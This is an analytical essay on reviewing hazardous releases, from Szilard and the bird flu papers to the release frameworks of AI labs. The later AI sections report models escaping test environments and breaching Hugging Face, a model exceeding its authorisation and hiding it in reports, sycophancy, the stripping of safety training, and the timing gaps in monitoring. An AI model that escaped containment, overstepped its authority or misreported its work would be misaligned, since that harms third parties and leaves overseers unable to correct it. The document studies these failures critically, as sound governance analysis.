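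The list also doesn't separate lasting refusals from delays. Nuclear power slowed in some countries and grew in others, and OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, too recently for the decision to be classified. Some of the refusals may also have been wrong. Grace notes that from the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. A review of that ban should have counted the deaths a vaccine might have prevented as well as the danger to volunteers.

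## Dual-use knowledge and releases that cannot be undone

A scientist who publishes a dangerous result cannot undo it, because everyone who has read it can go on using it, whereas a government that declines to use a weapon can reconsider, as Palmerston did during the siege of Sevastopol. This makes dual-use knowledge harder to review than a weapon. The harm depends on later users, and withholding the knowledge may also cause deaths, since research on a virus can lead to a vaccine.

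Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a result has an 80 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 20 percent chance of causing 3,000 deaths. Publishing now would save a net 200 lives on average. If the researchers could instead wait a year and find out which outcome to expect, they could publish only in the good case. Even if the delay meant saving 100 fewer lives in that case, waiting would save 720 lives on average. Waiting is less valuable if they are unlikely to learn anything, or if someone else is about to publish the same result.

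### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard kept his 1933 idea of a chain reaction secret because of its military uses. According to Ord, only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, thought of it before fission was discovered. Once fission became public in January 1939, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie all reached the idea independently within about a week. Szilard had meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to stay silent, but a bad cold delayed him.

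Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold his results, after long arguments. Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* on 18 March 1939. Szilard's friends then cabled the team in Paris to propose a joint halt to publication. Joliot-Curie answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already heard about similar work. On 22 April his team published a second paper in *Nature*, which reported that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office soon had its own project.

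Szilard had more success in 1940. He and Fermi had measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi wanted to publish the figure, but Szilard persuaded him not to. The German physicist Walther Bothe then tested graphite that was less pure than he realised and concluded that it was unsuitable. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged. Publishing Fermi's figure might not have changed this, since some German scientists suspected impurities and the army thought pure graphite too expensive. But it was possible to keep the figure secret because only a few people at one university knew it, whereas keeping the fission results secret would have required rival laboratories in several countries to stay silent.

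Withholding research can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem behind Szilard's difficulty. Suppose that a release would do more harm than good and that *n* people are each able to make it. Each independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

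1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1, the chance of a mistaken release is 10 percent with one person, 65 percent with ten and 88 percent with twenty. The risk grows even though nobody in this example is selfish, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. To bring the chance for ten people back down to 10 percent, each would have to be wrong only about 1 percent of the time. These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. Scientists with the same training often make the same mistake, which brings the chance closer to the 10 percent for one person.

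Bostrom and colleagues give Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody, but he confided in colleagues when war broke out. A memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in March 1940 did more than Rotblat to start the British bomb project, so the paper overstates his role when it credits him with triggering it. But he did change his mind alone, because of a belief about Germany that he later thought mistaken.

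The first of the paper's three remedies is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this is awkward when the evidence is itself dangerous. The second is for each person to discount their own judgement by asking what the release is likely to be worth if everyone else able to make it has decided against it. In one worked example, the only person able to make a release should go ahead whenever its estimated value is above zero. If four people have the choice, each should require an estimate that exceeds zero by at least the typical error in such estimates.

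The third remedy is to accept a group's decision whether or not one agrees with it. The group might follow an existing law or hold a majority vote. With ten voters who are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance that six or more wrongly favour release is below 2 in 10,000. Choosing the voters is harder, because a vote among those able to make the release leaves out anyone who thought the work too dangerous and never learned how to do it, as well as everyone the release might harm.

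*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that such remedies favour inaction. It argues that people already defer too much to friends and superiors, and that societies punish dissenters, so a principle of conformity would slow progress further. Its examples of people who did good by defying others include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often driven progress, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse can be real even if other pressures have outweighed it.

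The objection holds against a general habit of conformity, but majority voting doesn't favour inaction. A majority vote also corrects the opposite error, where a single person can block a good proposal. If ten people each have a veto and each independently objects to 10 percent of good proposals, they will block about 65 percent of them. The consensus rule in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons creates this problem.

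The essay makes an exception for weapons technology, but says that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor danger there. Joliot-Curie is a counterexample, since he did not want to help Germany.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, suggests a better way to limit the principle, by asking researchers for more caution where nobody will check their decision afterwards. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong expects such checks to be missing with rare catastrophes, weak regulation and new technologies. His main example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. Defenders of that research relied on reviews by colleagues with similar priorities.

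### Asilomar and the bird flu papers

Biologists showed in the 1970s that a whole field could postpone experiments. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain work with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk. Two Nobel laureates, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, opposed the restrictions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

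Asilomar was closer to a safety review than to the model of ethical restraint it is often called. The organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and most of the people deciding wanted to do the experiments themselves. Their task was also easier than Szilard's, because they had to delay experiments that they could start later, and few laboratories could yet do the work.

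Deliberate misuse was the central question about two bird flu studies in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each led a team that created a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's.

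By then, the revised papers had made clear that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. The board had also heard new arguments, some in a classified briefing, that the details could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials had found no workable way to give the details only to people with a good reason to see them, which ruled out the December compromise. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting had favoured full publication.

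These are good reasons to change a vote, but one member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. Both votes also came too late for the board to consider whether anyone should create the viruses, which already existed. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference, too. The board's first recommendation allowed several months to learn more. After the second, the journals published the work, so a third vote could not have had any effect.

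### American rules for pathogen research

The dispute moved the government towards reviewing such research before funding it. In October 2014 it paused funding for some gain-of-function research on flu, SARS and MERS. Such research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 under a new framework that required funding agencies to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen to a review group at the Department of Health and Human Services. The group had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the research was ethically justifiable. On paper, this was one of the few true ethical reviews that any government has required.

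By early 2023 the group had reviewed three projects. That January the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had given agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated" and had disclosed too little about who did the reviewing. The same month, the department's inspector general reported on grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan. NIH had recognised possible risks in the research but decided that the review group did not need to see it. NIH then failed to follow up promptly on a progress report that arrived nearly two years late. Without a common standard, outsiders could not tell whether three was the right number of referrals.

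A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he blamed the previous administration for weak oversight and suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous until a new policy was in place. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work.

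The replacement came almost eleven months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that officials replaced a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on a project's possible consequences.

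| Type of research | Status under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways, and could seriously harm society | No federal funding |
| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function: could have such a result | Federal funding only after a single independent body has reviewed it |
| Research involving countries or institutions "of concern" | No federal funding |
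| Other risky research abroad | Federal funding only after an assessment of the threat and of local oversight |

The independent body must include experts in ethics and security as well as biology, publish its members' names, and report each year on its recommendations. It normally has 90 days to review a project, or 30 in an emergency or when national security requires it. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create it and have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous research continues until both the guidance and the review system exist.

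The new body mainly checks that a project won't fall into the banned category, whereas the 2017 group could approve a dangerous project if it was worth the risk. A ban keeps researchers from arguing that every project is exceptional, but it may also stop work whose benefits would have justified it. Under a footnote in the policy, however, reviewers are supposed to weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm.

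Researchers still classify their own proposals first, so the weakness that the auditors found in 2023 could return. The U.S. Government has tried to prevent this by setting penalties of up to five years without federal life-science funding and by letting the independent body audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declare harmless. Institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the rules, because banning their work would require a new law. Journals, too, need only consider reviewing risky manuscripts more strictly, even though publication cannot be reversed.

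### Software flaws the government keeps

Publishing a software flaw is often the way to protect people from it. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. A government that finds one can use it to break into an enemy's computers, or tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone. The United States makes this choice through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it created in 2010 and kept secret until 2014.

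Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how U.S. agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw. The agency that finds the flaw recommends keeping it secret or disclosing it. The other agencies learn of it within one business day and have five days to respond. If they disagree, a board of agency representatives votes. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret, or within a day if criminals or foreign governments start using it.

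Under the 2017 charter, the board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely others are to find the flaw. It weighs these risks against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, and considers whether the government could get the same benefit another way. It also considers the effects on American companies and allies. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw. This review is better than most in that officials must compare alternatives and revisit their decision.

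Its record is harder to judge. The government has said it discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the only published count, 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were under review for the first time, and the board had kept the other 10 in earlier years. The office didn't publish how many flaws the board kept that year. The board would have kept about 3 new flaws if the 29 were 90 percent of those it reviewed, and 29 if they were half. The intelligence agencies also don't record how many disclosed flaws get fixed. Some flaws never reach the board, including those that agencies buy under a confidentiality agreement.

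Keeping a software flaw secret isn't necessarily the cautious choice, because someone may steal the means to exploit it. The US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers obtained the tool it used. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many users hadn't installed it by May, when attackers used the tool to disable computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals.

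Other people may find the same flaw, and AI has made this more likely. Anthropic used to give software makers 90 days before it published a flaw, but on 16 November 2026 it cut this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. The company explained that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws, will move from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers might burn out under the shorter deadlines.

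If rediscovery is now common, a secret flaw is less valuable to the government and more dangerous to everyone else, so the board should keep fewer flaws secret. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process should change because of the number of flaws AI will find. The White House has created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate fixes for such flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists the Department of War among the three agencies that manage it. Companies deciding whether to take part will want to know whether their reports could also help the department's hackers.

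### Downloadable model weights

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, strengthen its safeguards and switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it loses this control over the copies people download. Weights shared with a limited group can also leak. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

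People who have the weights can also retrain the model. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for less than $200. A licence that forbids misuse lets the company sue violators only if it can identify them. A safety review that tests the model only with its safeguards in place therefore misses what a determined misuser could do after removing them.

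Openness has substantial benefits. Outside researchers can study a model without the company's permission, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone. Smaller firms and poorer countries can build on it without depending on a few American or Chinese companies. These users benefit from a release that nobody can withdraw, since a company or government might otherwise cut them off for bad reasons. Openness also helps defenders, who can adapt a model to find flaws in their own software.

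Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that reviewers should assess marginal risk, the harm that open weights would add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. This is the right comparison for a single release, because a model that only repeats what is in a library adds little danger. But if ten developers each publish a model slightly more capable than the last, each release may look harmless while the total risk becomes large.

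Reviewers should also distinguish the claim that a comparable model is already available to download from the claim that someone will publish one soon, which developers may confuse. Reviewers can check the first claim, and if it is true, withholding another model achieves little. The second is the argument from competition, and it needs the same evidence as before. If developers all believe it, they can bring about the release that each of them expected from the others.

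Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested the worst case by training versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They concluded that these versions stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could do. This test was much more relevant than one with the safeguards on, but OpenAI was judging its own product and couldn't test methods that people would invent later.

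Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues found that models trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing biology. The models could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so the method works best when the information is hard to find.

The unilateralist's curse applies to any group of developers with similar models, because one of them can release what all the others have withheld. A national law could take the choice away from individual companies, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this may only move the problem to governments, since the most permissive country decides for the rest. An international agreement would be better but much harder to reach. Without one, a developer that withholds its weights can expect only to gain time.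 That time is useful if others use it to fix software or improve defences against disease. A developer that first offers the model as a hosted service can also learn how people misuse it while still able to turn it off.

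## How AI companies decide whether to release a model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each follow a safety framework, which they wrote themselves and can change, when they decide whether to release a model. The steps are similar at all three companies. Staff test what the model can do, compare the results with capability thresholds, and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Executives or an internal council then decide.

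### Before the frameworks

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible news stories. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

The staged release gave researchers time to study how well people and software could recognise the model's writing. Prolonging it would not have been useful, because two computer scientists had published a replica of the full model in August. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The danger turned out to be small, but OpenAI could not have known this in February, and the nine-month wait did little harm.

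OpenAI made that decision alone. In October 2023 it described a Deployment Safety Board that it had since set up with Microsoft, its largest investor. Each company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model the board covered.

In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had approved the tests only afterwards. Microsoft's staff may have thought that a small trial inside a search engine did not count as deployment. Whatever the reason, the test went ahead without anyone overruling the board, because the board could veto only releases that were submitted for review.

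### Testing what a model can do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It tracks an ability only if the danger it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with the danger posed by tools available in 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

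Before a release, staff give the model the best available tools and run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can then ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts.

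A model that scores below the threshold before release can cross it later, without any change to the model itself, if people find better ways to use it. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent on a set of hacking tasks and the model solves 52 percent. Six months later, after its release, someone writes a program that helps the model plan long tasks, and it solves 64 percent. For this reason, OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do and promises to test again as techniques improve.

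OpenAI has two thresholds for each ability, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing dangers considerably worse, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer networks. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In hacking, this means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

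Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model reaches the fourth if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The company admits that it cannot yet specify in detail how it will test whether a model has crossed a threshold.

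In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which was sensible given the doubtful result.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Its September 2025 framework added a level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework five months earlier because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Two companies with similar products can therefore test for different dangers and each report that its model passed.

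### Judging the safeguards

A model above a threshold may still be safe to release if its safeguards work. At OpenAI, staff write a report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. To show that a malicious user could not cause the harm, staff can argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. They need separate arguments that the model would not cause harm by itself, such as that it follows instructions consistently or has no access to the systems it would need.

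Suppose people send a model 10,000 requests a month for help with serious attacks. The model refuses 95 percent of them and monitors stop 90 percent of the rest, so fifty succeed. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but this wording doesn't settle whether fifty is acceptable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework commits the company to little.

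A single number would mislead, since fifty curious students are less dangerous than one skilled gang, but OpenAI could still name in advance the evidence that would make it hold a model back. Otherwise, its staff can decide what counts as sufficient after they have seen the results, when the product is ready to release.

Google DeepMind uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced them too. A company writing a safety case has to state its reasoning, so critics can look for weak steps. But engineers developed the method for mature technologies. Ziosi and colleagues warn that it is less useful when risks are numerous or poorly understood, and that it may create a false sense of safety because it can't rule out unknown dangers. The collider calculations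 had the same difficulty, since most of the remaining risk came from possible flaws in the argument.

### Who decides and what they publish

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms | Internal experts who draft a risk report, colleagues who criticise it, and usually some outsiders |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy |
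| Role of the board | Its safety committee oversees decisions, and the board may reverse them | The board usually receives the report after approval, but must approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing |
| What the public gets | Test results and the reasons for major releases, with redactions | A risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when a release is significantly more capable |

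The Safety Advisory Group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which can reject its recommendations or decide without it under the framework. The group therefore can't block a release by withholding its advice. Its members are also supposed to make their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This instruction is reasonable for choosing between two equally good safeguards, but it could discourage members from recommending that OpenAI not release a model at all.

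At Anthropic, any report that depends heavily on comparisons with rivals needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can also request an outside review of any risk report. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must accept the safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level.

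Some of the duty to publish now comes from law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the one in the company's own definition of severe harm. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. This requirement is useful, although the company still decides what is acceptable.

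Employees may be the best-informed critics of a company's release decisions. Anthropic promises not to use contracts that stop employees from raising safety concerns in public, and to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of them. Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why, but an objector at Anthropic would at least have colleagues who had read the same evidence.

After release, the companies monitor use and can block accounts or withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. Some testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off, but the company released it because the measured results looked good. OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model was a hosted service. The company's framework is vaguer about withdrawal than about release.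 If there is information that safeguards aren't working as expected, OpenAI promises to check it and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't commit to suspending the model in the meantime.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, including makers of widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking, so the company appears to have restricted the model at its own discretion.

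Staged access makes sense here because if defenders get the model three months before attackers do, they can fix flaws that both would otherwise have found at the same time. But it also means a private company chooses whose systems to protect first, and a hospital or small developer outside the first group has to wait.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, a threshold written into its 2025 framework. Under that framework, OpenAI was supposed to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

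Instead, the model arrived before OpenAI had updated its framework. The company tightened its security, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused only the work on the model that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's best defence is that a halt is meant to prevent unsafe work, and it stopped the unsafe work. It could also argue that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, but its own practice is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. OpenAI was also writing the standard for Critical models when it already had such a model and wanted to sell it. A threshold is supposed to settle in advance what a company will do under that pressure, but this one settled only part of OpenAI's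 response.

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and it began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of approved testers can use the model's full abilities. The safeguards therefore depend partly on the model's refusals and partly on whether OpenAI has chosen trustworthy testers. On 5 November the company announced another model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, according to its *Safety* news page.

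### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up at an obstacle, but persistence can lead a model to act without permission.

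If you ask an assistant to book a flight and your card has expired, a lazy one gives up. An overly persistent one finds your partner's card in a shared folder, pays with that, and reports only that the flight is booked. A false or incomplete report makes the misuse of the card worse, because you don't know there is anything to correct.

Jain did not link the decision to a capability threshold. But OpenAI can count a model's obedience to instructions as a safeguard, and a model that exceeds its authority weakens that safeguard whatever its hacking score. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but objected that OpenAI had not explained what it meant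 by scope and authorisation, and said such choices should not depend solely on a voluntary process. Both comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

The decision shows that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety at least sometimes. It is weaker evidence about the company's procedure, because OpenAI made it a week after one of its models had bypassed network controls, when its chief executive was calling for a slowdown and a White House meeting on AI was due the next day. Scripps News describes the decision as a delay, and the length of that delay will be better evidence of the company's standards than the announcement was.

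### Harm before release

In July 2026, unreleased models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A review at release would have come too late to prevent the harm to Hugging Face.

A good test is itself dangerous. To learn the worst a model can do, testers have to remove its refusals, give it powerful tools and ask it to attack something. Baronchelli adds that testers can't always predict how a group of AI agents will behave by testing each one alone, so agents that behave well alone may still be dangerous in large numbers.

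OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. The company had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which a model used tools. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let advanced models run code or use tools with possible internet access. It later paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

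These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account.

OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to the August figures, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour before the order, which is a long time for software that can attack a network. The monitoring also uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

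OpenAI stopped important work for two weeks and then for 11 days without waiting for a rival to do the same. This makes it harder for a leading company to claim that competition leaves no time for a review lasting a few weeks, though it doesn't show that OpenAI could pause for six months without falling behind.

Since November, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from the research environment to employee use, and another before public release. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and moniters every internal deployment that uses tools. These measures are an improvement because employees may let a model work with the company's messages, code and computer systems. But decisions about employee use only "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, so the group that reviews releases might not see them.

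Anthropic handles internal deployment mostly by reporting on it. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its next risk report must also discuss whether the decision to deploy the model still looks reasonable. Executives could be more careful if they know they will have to defend the decision publicly. But publication can't prevent a deployment that began a month earlier, and Anthropic may have used the model in that time to help build its successor.

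Outsiders know little about how AI companies made release decisions before 2026. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some researchers suspect that internal governance was largely absent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. No court has ruled on these claims. The same week as the lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements to let four outside evaluators work with its internal models and records.

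### Is this ethical review?

Most of the procedure is safety review. When OpenAI's advisory group examines a model above a threshold, it can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose better safeguards and different conditions. The review has no separate step for asking whether the release is worth its risks, so a model with sufficient safeguards can be released without anyone having to explain why it is needed.

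A companion model that is useless for weapons and hacking but keeps lonely teenagers talking for six hours a day would stay below every threshold that OpenAI and Anthropic have set. Both companies deal with such products under other policies, and OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers in October. A framework for catastrophic risk can fairly leave out other harms. But if different teams check different harms against different rules, someone still has to ask whether the whole release is justified, and OpenAI's framework assigns that job only to the chief executive.

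Anthropic comes closer to an ethical review. In each risk report, it must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why. It could therefore conclude that a model shouldn't be on the market even if its safeguards work. Anthropic must also admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

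The weakness is that when Anthropic relies on comparisons with rivals, it can count its own ability to do safety research and influence policy among the benefits. Almost any profitable release helps with both. A company that sincerely believes it is more careful than its rivals could use this reasoning to approve one release after another while the total risk grew. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can even report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still proceed.

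Neither company's procedure requires it to compare who bears the risk with who benefits. Customers choose to use a model and investors choose to fund it, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A calculation of total benefits could favour a release even if the people most at risk gained nothing from it. The companies consult experts and publish documents, which helps others to object, but nobody on the reviewing bodies is assigned to represent people outside the company.

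OpenAI argues that models like Astra can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so withholding them also leaves people exposed. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, but it doesn't by itself justify a wide release, since most of the public doesn't defend computer networks.

Anthropic replies with a version of the argument from competition, that a company that pauses alone may let less careful developers set the pace. The company's policy requires some evidence about those rivals when comparisons with them affect a decision, which is one of the policy's better features.

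Executives already exercise wide discretion over whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI decides this by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and Anthropic relies on whether an argument is strong. Asking executives to justify the release as well would therefore not sacrifice much certainty. A defender of the frameworks could also argue that thresholds are safer than open-ended moral judgement, because an executive who wants to release a model can usually find a moral reason for it, whereas a test score is harder to argue with. That argument would be strong if the scores decided the matter.

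OpenAI normally publishes the details of its assessment when it launches a model, and Anthropic's analysis of a significantly more capable model is due at release. OpenAI's August warning about Astra was an exception. An outsider who finds a serious flaw in the reasoning can therefore usually only ask the company to withdraw a model that customers are already using.

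## Who reviews, and who can stop a deployment

An outsider can influence a release before customers have the model only if the company or the law gives them access early enough. Even then, the outsider may depend on the company in other ways. A reviewer's independence has five parts:

- **Appointment:** who chooses the reviewers and who can dismiss them.
- **Pay:** who funds the work and can cut it off.
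- **Access:** whether the reviewers see the models and records they need, or only what the company selects.
- **Publication:** whether they can publish their findings without permission.
- **Power to stop:** whether a deployment can go ahead against their decision.

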